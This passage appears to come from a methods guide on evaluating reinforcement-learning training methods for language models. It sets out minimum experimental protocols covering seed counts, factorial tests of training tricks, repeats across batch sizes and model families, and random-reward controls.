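- Decide on the prompt, answer-checker, length limit and final checkpoint in advance, and test the starting model under the same conditions.
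- Report the difference with its interval, and name the model, batch size and training length to which it applies.

Five seeds per method reliably detect a difference of about twice the spread between seeds. Smaller differences will usually remain inconclusive.

### A minimum protocol for a large budget

A group that can afford about 70 moderate runs, fewer than the 96 language-model runs in Wei and colleagues' study, can also test why a method works and where it stops working:

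- Train the old and new methods with and without the accompanying tricks, with three learning rates and then three new seeds for each of the four combinations (24 runs).
- Use a fractional factorial on a small model to find which tricks matter (16 runs for up to eight tricks).
- Repeat the main comparison at a second batch size, with equal numbers of answers and newly tuned learning rates (12 runs).
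- Repeat it on a second model family, using tests written after both models' release (12 runs).
- Train both methods with random rewards, using four seeds each (8 runs).
- Before extending a run to full length, publish a forecast from its first half, and train the comparison method for just as long.

Three seeds are enough for the repeated comparisons only if the spread between seeds is small, so the group should measure it early and move runs from less important tests if more seeds are needed. If the group can do only one full-length run, that run can test whether the recipe remains stable and follows the forecast. The ranking of the two methods still depends on the moderate runs and may not hold at the larger scale.
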